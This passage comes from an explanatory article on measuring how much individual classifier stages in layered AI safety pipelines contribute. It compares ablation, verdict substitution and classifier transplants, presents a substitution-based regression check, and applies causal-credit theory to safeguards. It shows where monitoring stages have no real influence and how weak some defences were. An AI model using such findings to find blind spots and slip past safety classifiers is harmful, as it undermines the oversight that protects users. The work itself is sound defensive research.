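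Leaving the inputs unresolved gave 135 changes because the release rule still let some of them through without a verdict. The fallback path treats a missing verdict as malicious, so it gave the same result as fixing the verdict to "malicious". Both gave 12 changes, all of them improvements, because the 12 prompts the arbitrator normally released were attacks.

With the arbitrator's verdict fixed to "benign", the gateway released 152 prompts, including those 12. With the verdict fixed to "malicious", the gateway released none of the prompts that reached the arbitrator. The arbitrator could therefore affect at most 152 decisions.

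### Why no other classifier could have changed more

That limit applies to any classifier in the arbitrator's position, however good. To see why, take an input that reaches the stage. Let V = 1 if the classifier's verdict is benign, r = 1 if the release rule would accept a benign verdict for this input, and U = 1 if the gateway releases it. Each is 0 otherwise, and

U = V × r

Call the set of inputs that reach the stage B, and the part of B with r = 1 the admissible set, A. The argument then has three steps:

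1. For an input outside B, the decision doesn't depend on the stage, so changing the classifier changes nothing.
2. For an input in B but outside A, r = 0. U is then 0 for either verdict, and the gateway blocks the input.
3. For an input in A, r = 1, so U = V. The verdict decides.

Two classifiers can therefore lead to different decisions only on inputs in A. A tester measures the size of A by fixing the verdict to "benign" and counting how many of the stage's inputs get out. For BARBICAN, A has 152 members and B has 7,453.

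A changed decision may be better or worse, so it is also useful to know how many *correct* decisions a classifier could add. Divide A into harmless inputs and attacks. Fixing the verdict to "malicious" blocks all of A, so a real classifier can improve on it only by releasing harmless inputs in A. Fixing the verdict to "benign" releases all of A, so a real classifier can improve on it only by blocking attacks in A. Compared with the better of the two fixed verdicts, the gain can't exceed the smaller of the two groups:

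greatest possible gain = min(harmless inputs in A, attacks in A)

In BARBICAN, all 152 were attacks, so even a perfect classifier would have gained nothing over a program that always answered "malicious". The arbitrator also received 237 harmless prompts, but the release rule would not have accepted a benign verdict for any of them.

The example pipeline has no such rule, so its output classifier has much more influence. Suppose 1,000 harmless requests arrive along with the 1,000 harmful ones, and the input classifier passes all the harmless ones. The output classifier then receives 1,000 harmless answers and 100 harmful ones, and can release any of them. The greatest possible gain is 100. If the classifier blocks 80 of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 10 of the harmless ones, the gain is 80 − 10 = 70. Deleting the classifier and allowing its traffic would have the same effect as substituting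 a fixed "allow" verdict, so both experiments would give the same result.

The argument relies on three assumptions. The release rule must use only the verdict, not other information such as the classifier's confidence. Decisions outside B must not depend on the stage. Nothing the pipeline carries over from one input to the next may affect its routing or thresholds.

*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a defence for AI agents, breaks the last assumption. If violations exceed 30% over the agent's last 20 actions, it checks later actions more strictly. Fixing one layer's verdict would therefore change which later actions reach another layer. BARBICAN has one rule that similarly depends on history. That rule never fired in the normal run and changed at most one decision in the other tests of the arbitrator.

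*SafeHarness* also contains a stage whose verdict has no effect on whether an input is flagged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found in its code that a language model examines an input only after a text pattern has matched, and that the layer flags the input if either the pattern matches or the model judges it unsafe. The pattern has always matched by the time the model runs, so the input is flagged regardless of the model's verdict. The model also rewrites the text before the agent sees it, which may protect the agent, but nobody has measured that effect separately.

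### Better classifiers in the same position

A fault in the arbitrator allowed a direct test of the bound. A wrong setting in its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the classifier, inserted markers for unknown words and turned a 29-piece input into 51 pieces. The team measured the damage by the classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing). Correcting the setting raised the arbitrator's AUC over the whole set of prompts from 0.392 to 0.855.

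The gateway's recall fell slightly, from 80.67% to 80.34%. The share of harmless prompts it blocked stayed at 4.16%. The repaired classifier returned a benign verdict 2,747 times, about twice as often as before, and the gateway released 53 of those prompts, up from 12. Every prompt it could release was an attack, so each extra release was a mistake.

A much better classifier gave benign verdicts that were wrong 93% of the time because 96.82% of the prompts that reached it were attacks. When nearly every prompt is an attack, even a good classifier's benign verdicts are mostly wrong, unless someone adjusts its threshold for that traffic.

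To test whether the repaired arbitrator was too weak for the improvement to show, the team put Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier, in the same position. On the prompts that reached the arbitrator, Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.916, compared with 0.368 for the original. It correctly recognised 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them. Only 16 decisions changed in the whole test.

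The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions, 577 of them for the better, when the team put it in the earlier stage that compares prompts with known attacks. Recall rose to 81.31% and the share of harmless prompts blocked fell to 3.69%. Scores from the earlier stage help decide which prompts the gateway forwards, so a better classifier has far more effect there.

However, a stage's admissible set can change when an earlier stage does. With Prompt Guard 2 already in the earlier stage, adding it as arbitrator too changed another 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. Because of the new scores from the earlier stage, some prompts met a release condition that none had met before, so benign verdicts that used to have no effect now let attacks through. A tester therefore has to recount the admissible set after any upstream change.

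### A cascade where the tests agree

Deletion and substitution sometimes give the same result. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a cascade of public classifiers, using the classifiers' recorded scores. Prompt Guard 2 blocks prompts with high scores, allows those with low scores and forwards the rest to Llama Guard 3. The pipeline accepts a benign verdict from Llama Guard 3 unless the prompt's Prompt Guard 2 score was near the top of the forwarded range.

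On the same 25,000 prompts, this cascade forwarded 3,541, of which 47.75% were attacks. A benign verdict could release 2,009 of the forwarded prompts, including 1,231 harmless ones.

| | BARBICAN | Public cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that reach the arbitrator | 7,453 | 3,541 |
| Share of those that are attacks | 96.82% | 47.75% |
| Decisions changed by deletion, inputs allowed | 674 | 2,253 |
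| Decisions a verdict can change | 152 | 2,009 |
| Greatest possible gain over a fixed verdict | 0 | 778 |

Fixing the verdict to "malicious" changed 1,288 decisions, and fixing it to "benign" changed 721. An ordinary ablation would have given roughly the right impression here. The classifier's quality also mattered, since Llama Guard 3 produced 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two fixed verdicts, which was two thirds of the possible gain.

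Moving a classifier into an influential position also gives its mistakes more effect. ProtectAI v2, another public classifier, separated attacks from harmless prompts about as well as Llama Guard 3, but as arbitrator it lost 289 correct decisions and gained 178. Its threshold suited general traffic better than the forwarded prompts. When the team put it in the first stage instead, recall rose from 90.96% to 94.47% on the main prompts but fell from 93.78% to 63.44% on a separate set.

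To find out when the tests give different results, the team varied which 3,000 prompts the cascade forwarded and how many of them a benign verdict could release. When at least 97% of the forwarded prompts were attacks, no classifier could have added more than 80 correct decisions. ProtectAI v2 added between 31 and 52, and only after the team used the correct labels to reset its threshold for each group. An operator wouldn't normally have those labels.

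How much deletion misstated a stage's influence depended mostly on the release rule. Deleting a stage and allowing its inputs changed more than nine times as many decisions as substitution when the rule accepted benign verdicts for a tenth of the forwarded prompts, but between 0.24 and 0.68 times as many when it accepted them for all the prompts. Ablation can therefore overstate or understate a stage's influence, and no standard correction factor would fix the figures.

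### What question each test answers

Each of the four operations asks what would have happened if something had been different, but they differ in what they change.

| Operation | Question |
|---|---|
| Deletion | What would the pipeline do without this stage, if it handled the stage's inputs in a stated way? |
| Substitution | What would it do if the stage always gave this verdict? |
| Repair | What would it do if the stage didn't have this fault? |
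| Transplant | What would it do with this other classifier in the same position? |

Substitution is closest to the override in a causal model. In the equation U = V × r, it sets V and keeps r. Deletion also changes the rules around the stage, which amounts to replacing several equations at once. Deletion is the right experiment for an operator who intends to remove the stage, provided the test turns it off in the same way the service will, but it is a poor way to find out what effect the stage's verdicts had.

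Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have met the same difficulty, because they often measure a component's importance by replacing its output with zero. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that performance can then fall both because the network has lost the component's information and because the zero may disrupt later components, which never received such a value in training. To reduce the second effect, they replace the output with whichever constant reduces performance least. For the median component of a small language model completing sentences with the right name, the effect measured this way was only 11.1% of the effect measured with zeros. A classifier is easier to test because it has only two verdicts, and a tester can fix each in turn.

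Like the but-for test, substitution counts only the cases in which the outcome depended on the verdict. BARBICAN's normal run had 152 such cases, consisting of the 140 admissible attacks that it blocked and the 12 that it released. Confident malicious verdicts led to 4,611 blocks, but the gateway would have made nearly all of them anyway because it blocks whatever it can't resolve. This resembles preemption in the sequential pipeline. A report can accurately state both that the arbitrator's verdicts led to 4,611 blocks and that at most 140 of those blocks depended on them.

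### How far the BARBICAN results carry

The bound follows from the routing and release rules, so it applies to any pipeline that meets the three assumptions. The numbers come from one gateway, which the researchers' group built. This gave them the access to repair it and replace its parts, but it also let them choose which interventions to run. They reduced that concern by reporting every run and releasing the records.

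The prompts are a bigger weakness, because the project's own generator wrote 20,519 of the 25,000. On a separate set drawn from public collections, the gateway caught only 31.2% of attacks and blocked 18.0% of harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2 on its own caught 78.2% of the attacks and blocked 16.9% of the harmless prompts. BARBICAN is therefore useful for studying how to measure what a stage contributes, but it isn't an example of a strong defence.

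The main finding did hold on the separate set. Only 43.65% of the prompts that reached the arbitrator there were attacks, so a benign verdict was correct for the rest. The transplanted Prompt Guard 2 correctly judged 114 prompts benign, but the gateway still blocked all of them because the release rule alone made the classifier's quality irrelevant.

The evidence is weaker for cases where deletion and substitution agree. When the team repeated the experiment with varied traffic on prompts from outside its generator, balanced groups never occurred. Llama Guard 3 was also barely better than guessing on this separate set, with an AUC of 0.560 on the prompts it received. The cascade itself was a simulation, not a deployed service.

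The experiments also used fixed prompts and classified text instead of letting agents carry out tasks. An attacker who adapts would send different traffic, so a red team has to count B and A again for its own prompts. A limit of 152 decisions in 25,000 doesn't mean an attacker could get at most 152 prompts through.

### Reporting rules and an automated check

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend that any ablation of a routed stage come with three pieces of information:

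- The traffic: what share of the inputs that reach the stage are attacks, how many of them a benign verdict could release, and how many of those are harmless.
- The meaning of "off": whether the pipeline allowed the stage's inputs, blocked them or used a fallback, and which outcomes the testers counted as blocks.
- A substitution beside every deletion: one run with the verdict fixed to "malicious" and one with it fixed to "benign", plus a transplant if a stronger classifier is available.

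BARBICAN can allow a request with restrictions, and the team counted this outcome as allowing the request. Counting it as a block would have removed nearly all of the arbitrator's measured effect.

These rules add little work, since testing the two fixed verdicts takes only two extra runs. They don't replace a test of the whole stack against an adaptive attacker.

The team also turned substitution into a check that software can run whenever engineers change the pipeline. It borrows from mutation testing, in which programmers break a program on purpose to see whether their tests notice. Here the broken versions are stages with fixed or random verdicts. The check works as follows:

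1. Run the pipeline normally, then with the stage's verdict fixed to "benign", and count B and A.
2. Work out the result for a fixed "malicious" verdict by treating every input in B as blocked.
3. Raise a flag if the real stage isn't significantly more accurate than each fixed verdict.
4. If A contains enough harmless inputs (the team used 25), compare the stage with many versions that give random verdicts, and raise a flag if it isn't clearly better than they are.
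5. Stop the update if there is a flag, unless the engineers have declared the stage redundant.

The team tested the check by planting four kinds of fault in the public cascade, using 42 combinations of traffic, release rule and classifier. They compared the check with a test for a significant drop in the whole system's accuracy and with a monitor on the classifier's AUC. The table gives the number of combinations in which each method detected the fault.

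| Planted fault | Substitution check | Accuracy test | AUC monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's scores reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Classifier's scores mostly random | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| Release rule never accepts a benign verdict | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Classifier's threshold far too low | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The AUC monitor was best at finding a broken classifier. Only the substitution check always noticed when a sound classifier's verdicts had stopped mattering.

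The researchers report no false alarms, but they count a flag as false only if the healthy classifier had beaten both fixed verdicts. In 25 of the 42 combinations, the check flagged the cascade before anyone planted a fault, usually because the classifier was adding little in that position. Engineers who install the check will probably need to spend time deciding which stages are redundant on purpose.

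The team also ran the check on six versions from BARBICAN's history, using the same arbitrator model throughout. In the early versions, the gateway's memory of known attacks still contained entries from the test prompts, and a benign verdict from the arbitrator could release 4,735 prompts, 3,309 of them harmless. After the engineers cleaned the memory, a benign verdict could release only about 150 prompts, none of them harmless. This change to another part of the gateway meant that the arbitrator could no longer improve on a fixed "malicious" verdict.

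## How the choice of events changes the verdict

An experiment shows what a pipeline does when one verdict changes, but someone first has to decide what counts as a layer, a verdict and an outcome. People who agree about everything the pipeline did can still disagree about which layer was a cause and how much credit it gets, because they made those decisions differently.

### Event structures

Computer scientists often describe a concurrent system, in which several processes run at once, with an event structure. This is a set of events with two relations between them. One event enables another if the second can't happen until the first has. Two events exclude each other if no run of the system can contain both. Two events related in neither way are concurrent, so they can happen in either order.

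A harmful request that the model would answer involves six possible events: the request arrives, the input classifier blocks it, the input classifier passes it, the model answers, the output classifier blocks the answer, and the output classifier passes the answer. In the sequential pipeline, these events allow three complete runs, which end with an input block, an output block or a harmful answer. An input block excludes an output block. The parallel pipeline allows four complete runs, and the two blocks are concurrent. The event structure therefore shows whether one block can preempt the other or the two can overdetermine a safe outcome.

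An event structure lists the runs that could happen but, unlike a causal model, doesn't specify which one would have happened if something in the actual run had been different. If the input classifier had passed a request that it blocked, the output classifier might have blocked the answer or passed it. The event structure allows both, while M₂ in the causal model determines which would have happened. A causal model also gives a value to things that didn't happen, such as B₂ = 0 when the output classifier blocks nothing, and lets the analyst hold that value fixed. Enabling is also weaker than causing, since a request's arrival enables a pass as much as a block.

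### Building the runs that didn't happen

Deriving a counterfactual from an event structure requires knowing how each component is supposed to behave. Fault ascription is the task of finding which components' faults made a system fail. *Fault Ascription in Concurrent Systems* (Gössler and Stefani, 2016) describes a system by the sets of events that can occur together, which allows it to handle logs that are incomplete or spread over several machines. Roughly, the analyst replaces one component's faulty behaviour in the log with behaviour its specification allows, then works out whether the system would still have failed. The fault was a necessary cause if the failure disappears, and a sufficient cause if the failure remains when every other component behaves correctly. When both classifiers miss, each miss is necessary for the harm but not sufficient.

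Whether a miss counts as a fault depends on the specification. Each miss is a fault if the input classifier must block every request on a list of forbidden subjects, but a single miss is not a fault if the classifier is allowed to miss up to 10% of them. A team could therefore reduce its share of the blame by promising less. The method also starts from a failure, so it doesn't identify which layer deserves credit when nothing goes wrong.

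Researchers also disagree about how to build the imagined runs. *Causality analysis and fault ascription in component-based systems* (2020), a later article on this framework, begins with the formal properties that any such method should have. It contrasts this approach with most work on counterfactuals, which relies on a set of toy examples.

Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, work from a log and the programs that each party should have followed. In their example, a user checks a server's encryption key with three notaries and accepts the key if at least two vouch for it. All three falsely vouch for an attacker's key, and the attacker gets into the user's account. The analysis first finds the shortest opening part of the log that is enough to reproduce the break-in. It then removes actions that only let a program continue and whose message content made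 no difference. The user's program waits for all three replies, but any two false ones settle the vote, so the analysis finds three causes, each containing a different pair of notaries. If three classifiers released an answer by majority vote and all three wrongly cleared it, the analysis would likewise find three causes, each containing a different pair of classifiers.

Datta and colleagues had to decide how closely an imagined run must follow the log, and they chose a definition of intermediate strictness. If the run only has to match the order of steps within each program, the violation may not recur, and the analysis misses causes. If it has to match the order of all steps across all programs, the analysis gives counterintuitive causes.

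They also separate breaking a rule from causing harm. In the film *Flight*, a pilot flies after drinking and taking cocaine, and the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff failed to replace a part. Both broke the rules, but only the maintenance staff caused the dive. Likewise, an operator may discover after an incident that the output classifier was out of date. If the current version would also have missed the answer, running the outdated one broke a rule but didn't change the outcome.

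### Adding variables

An analyst can always describe an incident in more detail by adding variables to its causal model. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, such additions can switch an event between cause and non-cause indefinitely, even if each one is a *conservative extension*, which leaves the relations among the existing variables unchanged.

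The proof starts with two unrelated events, A = 1 and B = 1, and adds variables in pairs:

1. Add X₁, which is actually 1, and let B be 0 if A and X₁ are both 0. Now A = 1 is a cause of B = 1, because B depends on A once X₁ is 0.
2. Add Y₁, which copies X₁. Let B be 0 if A, X₁ and Y₁ are all 0, and also if A is 1 while X₁ and Y₁ differ. To make B depend on A, one now has to set both X₁ and Y₁ to 0. But part (b) of the definition requires B to stay 1 when A is 1 and X₁ alone returns to its actual value, and it doesn't. So A = 1 is no longer a cause.
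3. Add X₂ and it is a cause again. Add Y₂ and it isn't, and so on.

The verdict on a classifier's false alarm can also change back and forth as variables are added, even though every model is accurate. In a model that contains only the block and the safe outcome, the block isn't a cause, because the user would have been safe anyway. Adding a variable for whether the request was harmful makes the block a cause, as in the earlier example of a blocked harmless request. If the model also includes whether the block stopped something harmful, the block is no longer a cause. Adding a variable for a different danger, such as hidden instructions in an attached document, makes it a cause again.

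Halpern also gives a condition that ends the alternation. He ranks situations by how normal they are, and an imagined situation can show that something is a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. Suppose that no situation in which a new variable departs from its equation is as normal as what actually happened. Then, however many such variables the analyst adds, a single event can change from a cause to a non-cause but can't change back. A combination of events can go from non-cause to cause, but only once.

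Halpern admits that the condition is strong but thinks it is often reasonable, because the things people leave out of a description usually take their expected values. This assumption is harder to accept for a red team, because testers deliberately insert hidden instructions that may be rare in ordinary traffic. A verdict may therefore be stable for the operator's traffic but unstable for the red team's.

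### Which failures count as possible

A causal model with fixed variables can be accurate for one range of possibilities and false for another. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald imagines a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things. It lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and it pecks a scarlet one. In a simple model, the pigeon pecks if the chip is red and doesn't if it isn't. If the only possible chips are the ones the factory makes, every red chip is scarlet and the model is accurate. If a chip could have been any colour, the model is false, because the pigeon would have ignored a crimson chip, which is also red.

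McDonald calls such a range of possibilities a *modal profile* and argues that causation holds only relative to one. The chip's being red caused Alice to peck given how the factory works, but not given all the colours a chip might have had.

The choice of test set can change whether a causal claim is true. Suppose a classifier recognises only requests that name a pathogen, and every biology request in the test set names one. The claim "the classifier blocked the request because the request was about biology" is then true of the test set but not of everything users might ask.

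The possibilities also affect which variables an analyst may use. The values of one variable should exclude each other and cover all the alternatives, and different variables should represent distinct events. In one of McDonald's examples, a switch and a single piece of copper wire can light only one of two lamps at a time, so one variable should represent both lamps. If someone could add a second wire, the lamps need separate variables. Similarly, two classifiers should share a variable if the router can send an answer to only one of them, but they need separate variables if engineers could set the router to use both.

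In another example, a prince agrees to water a plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. It seems odd to say that eating biscuits killed it. But suppose the greenhouse is unlocked only during the 20 minutes when biscuits are available at the far end of the palace. Relative to those facts, eating the biscuits was a cause of the plant's death. The same pattern can arise on a server that has time to run only one classifier on each answer. If it runs a privacy check and a harmful answer gets out, the privacy check was a cause relative to the server's present capacity, which suggests changing which classifier takes priority. If the operator could have added capacity, running the check was irrelevant, which suggests buying another server.

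The disagreement about the fielder and the wall can be described in the same way. When both classifiers in a sequential pipeline would have blocked, the input classifier's block is a cause only if the possibilities the analyst considers include the output classifier failing. If the output classifier was down for maintenance and the analyst holds that fixed, the input classifier's block is a but-for cause.

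McDonald insists that causation is still not a matter of opinion, because once the possibilities are fixed, so is what causes what. But no range of possibilities is uniquely correct, so "the input classifier prevented the output" is incomplete until someone says which failures of the output classifier they are allowing for.

### An antidote without poison

Two cases can also share the same equations and still seem different because one of the imagined alternatives is strange. One is the bodyguard's antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned, an example that Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston. Death requires poison and no antidote, just as harm in the parallel pipeline requires a miss by both classifiers:

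death = poison × no antidote

H = M₁ × M₂

Both factors are 0 in each case. Many people would credit each classifier with some part in the safe outcome, but most deny that the antidote saved anyone. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can't give both answers.

A classifier that blocks a request the model would have refused anyway could belong with either case. With C = 1 if the model would comply, the equation is H = C × M₁, and again both factors are 0. If the refusal counts as a second safeguard, both safeguards worked. If it means that no harmful answer was coming, the classifier is like an antidote in unpoisoned coffee. The case isn't rare, since the probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked hardly any prompts that would have produced a harmful answer.

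Hitchcock and Hall both proposed in 2007 to separate such cases by distinguishing a system's default state from departures from it. Beckers and Vennekens (2014) explain Hall's version in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in at least one variant of what happened, where each variable in a variant either keeps its actual value or returns to its default. If the default is that there is no poison, no variant contains poison, so the antidote isn't a cause. If the default is that a classifier doesn't block, each block is a cause, because the outcome depends on it in the variant where the other classifier's block is removed.

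Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, instead rank whole situations by how normal they are and ignore any that are less normal than the actual one. They give rank 0 to coffee with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to coffee with one of them and rank 2 to coffee with both, and conclude that the antidote isn't a cause of the drinker's survival. Their ranks don't support this conclusion. The actual situation has only the antidote and the imagined one has only the poison, so both have rank 1 and the rule doesn't exclude the antidote. *Graded Causation and Defaults*, also by Halpern and Hitchcock, corrects the problem by allowing situations to be incomparable. The antidote and the poisoning are unusual in different ways, so neither situation is at least as normal as the other. An imagined situation counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one,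 so the antidote isn't a cause.

Under this rule, the verdict on the refused request depends on what the model usually does. Suppose the classifier passes text by default. GPT-6 Astra refused nearly all of OpenAI's adversarial biology prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused very few. Compliance is unusual for Astra, as poison is in coffee, so a block on a request it would have refused isn't a cause. For Sol, compliance is normal. If the classifier blocks one of the rare requests Sol would have refused, the block is a cause, because the imagined situation in which Sol complies and the classifier does nothing is more normal than what happened.

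But Halpern and Hitchcock list several meanings of "normal": what happens most often, what morality requires, what an institution's policies say, and how a part is supposed to function. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, although only assistants are allowed to, and the receptionist then has none left to take an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant −1.2. A second team found a smaller gap, 4.05 against 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 7. If company policy makes the input classifier responsible for biology, readers will probably blame it more than the output classifier when both miss.

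Using frequency as the norm denies reliable safeguards causal credit. If an input classifier blocks 90% of harmful requests, a miss is abnormal. The rule then excludes the situation in which it misses, so the block doesn't count as a cause of safety, even if the model would have complied and no other layer existed. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a referee's worry that, on their account, a typical event can never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. They reply that a concept of cause that treats all factors alike belongs with the equations, and that everyday talk of causes is useful because it is selective. This selectivity may explain why people blame a match for a fire and not the oxygen, but it is a poor way to credit safeguards, since a classifier would lose credit by becoming reliable. Treating "let the text through" as the default avoids this problem.

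Defaults do help with test traffic. In another of Hitchcock's examples, two bodyguards stage a foiled poisoning. One adds an antidote, and the other adds poison only after that. Most people deny that the antidote saved the victim, since without it there would have been no poison, but the equations match those of ordinary preemption. Halpern and Hitchcock reach the same verdict as most people by ranking the ways the poison could depend on the antidote. Poison that arrives without any antidote is the least normal of these, so the rule ignores it. Some operators might similarly send a planted harmful request to a classifier only after a health check shows that it is running. By the same reasoning, an operator shouldn't count blocks of these requests as prevented harms.

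### Adding the missing event instead

McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, objects that norms conflict with one another, and that if office rules about pens help decide what causes what, causation no longer exists independently of people's minds. McDonald's solution is to add an event that the coffee model leaves out, the neutralising of the poison. Let N = 1 if this happens:

N = poison × antidote

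death = poison × (1 − N)

The antidote can affect survival only through N, and there was no poison to neutralise, so the antidote isn't a cause. The same addition distinguishes a neighbourhood patrol that stops a burglar from one that is out on a night when no burglar comes.

Under the general rule, *Evident Mediation*, a model may omit an event that *fully mediates* between a cause and its effect, meaning that the cause acts only through that event. For example, throwing a rock breaks a window only because the rock hits it, so the model can leave out the hit. A model must include any event that only *partially mediates*. Neutralisation partially mediates between poison and death because poison also has an effect that doesn't pass through neutralisation. In the sequential pipeline, the output classifier's actual block, B₂, partially mediates between the input classifier's miss and harm, so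 the model must include B₂, the variable that gave the input classifier credit for preemption.

The rule seems to give different answers for the input and output classifiers when the model would have refused the request anyway. If the input classifier blocks the request, it prevents the model's refusal. That refusal is an event like B₂, and including it makes the input block a preempting cause. If the output classifier instead flags the text of the model's refusal, the missing event is the withholding of a harmful answer, since the model didn't produce one. The flag is therefore like the antidote and isn't a cause.

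This conflicts with the rule based on defaults, which gave no credit to an input block in front of Astra. An advantage of McDonald's rule is that engineers can check it against the code, but it still requires agreement about what counts as a separate event. "Blocked a request that would have led to harm" only combines two facts that the model already contains, although it might look like an event missing from the input stage.

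### Counting one classifier as two

Numerical shares of credit also depend on how the pipeline is described. With independent misses, the input classifier's Shapley value is 0.54 and the output classifier's is 0.44. An engineer might list the output classifier as two classifiers, perhaps because identical copies run on separate servers. The copies always agree, so the pipeline blocks exactly what it did before.

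Of 1,000 harmful requests, the 720 that every layer would block now have three claimants instead of two, so the input classifier gets credit for 240 of them instead of 360. It keeps the 180 that it alone would block. Its share falls to 0.42, and each copy of the output classifier gets 0.28. With k copies, the input classifier's share is

0.18 + 0.72/(k + 1)

The other classifier's credit approaches 0.18, its loss on removal, as the number of copies k of the output classifier grows. The output team could raise its total from 0.44 to 0.56 by listing its classifier twice. If credit were based on loss on removal instead, both copies would score zero, because removing either one changes nothing.

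The Owen value prevents the inflation by grouping players. The Shapley value averages over all joining orders, but the Owen value averages only over those in which the members of each group join one after another. If the two copies form a group, the input classifier joins first in half of these orders, adding 0.90, and last in the other half, adding 0.18, so its share is again 0.54. The copies get 0.22 each, which restores the output layer's total of 0.44.

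The analyst still has to choose the groups. If the input classifier and one copy came from the same supplier, grouping by supplier would make the input classifier's share 0.36.

| How the analyst describes the output layer | Input classifier | Output layer in total |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Two classifiers, no groups | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Two classifiers, grouped as one layer | 0.54 | 0.44 |
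| Two classifiers, one grouped with the input classifier | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Whether classifiers count as one layer or several depends on the type of failure. Two copies of one model file make the same misjudgements, so they count as one layer for catching harmful answers. If they run on separate servers, one can keep working when the other crashes, so they count as two layers against an outage.

### Whether verdicts should depend on the description

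Halpern and Pearl see this dependence as a strength, because both sides can then give reasons for their choice of model. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a car crash that a traffic engineer attributes to the road, a sociologist to the nearby pub and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. Each has chosen different variables, and each answer is reasonable. The choice of variables is partly subjective, but once it is made, the facts determine the equations that relate them.

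Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, want an analysis that determines causes "independently of how the story is told". They consider two lamps controlled by three dials, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The first lamp is on if any two dials agree. The second is on if at least one of the three values appears on no dial. These rules always give the same result, because the dials show all three values exactly when no two agree. When the dials are set to 1, −1 and −1, both lamps are on. Under Halpern's modified definition, each of the two dials at −1 is a cause of the first lamp being on. For the second lamp, the dial at 1 is also a cause.

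The extra cause appears because the second rule has a separate variable for each missing value. The value 1 isn't missing, since the first dial shows it. If we hold that fact fixed and turn the first dial to 0, no value counts as missing and the second lamp goes off. Rewriting the rule that combines three classifiers' ratings could likewise change the causes without changing any decision.

That objection is serious if the extra variables are only lines in a formula. It is weaker if each one is a separate service that can get stuck, because the second lamp can then fail in ways the first can't, so the two designs are no longer equivalent. Allowing variables only for things that can change separately in the real system could settle much of the disagreement.

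Other rules narrow the choice further. Halpern and Hitchcock say that no variable should be logically tied to another, and suggest that extra variables affect verdicts only if they open a new path between events. If adding detail no longer changes the verdict, that is a strong reason to accept the model. Evident Mediation makes the idea about paths more precise. But none of these rules determines whether to count a backup's crash as possible.

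### What code and logs can settle

Some of these choices aren't open to a red team, because the software has already made them.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Does one block keep the other classifier from running? | The pipeline's code |
| Which classifier received the text, and which flagged it first? | Routing records and timestamps |
| What would a layer that didn't run have done? | A rerun on the saved text |
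| Should the backup's failure count as possible? | A judgement, informed by miss rates and past outages |
| Is a refusal or a block the normal case? | A choice of traffic and of norm |
| Are two classifiers one layer or two? | The kind of failure under discussion |

For example, a log can show the order of events. In Beckers and Vennekens's version of the two children throwing rocks, one has a 0.9 chance of breaking the bottle and the other a 0.8 chance, the same as the block rates of the example's two classifiers. The bottle breaks with probability 0.98 in whatever order one applies the causal laws, but the cause depends on the order. Under their definition, anything that happens after the bottle breaks is irrelevant, so the first accurate rock is the cause. Similarly, if two classifiers run in parallel and the software acts on the first flag, timestamps identify the cause.

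Logs can help identify causes only if engineers planned for this. Gössler and colleagues argue that designers of safety-critical systems should be required to log everything needed to find the causes of important events. They also warn that a causal model drawn up by hand may not match the software. For example, a diagram might show the output classifier checking every answer when the routing rules have been skipping some since the last update. Deriving the model's equations from the deployed configuration is safer.

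Analysts can use logs and code to inform the judgements in the last three rows of the table, but they still have to make those judgements themselves. Suppose the output classifier has crashed on three days in the past year, and both classifiers were working when the input classifier blocked a request. Two analysts with identical logs could disagree about whether the input classifier prevented anything, because one might allow for a crash that day and the other might not.
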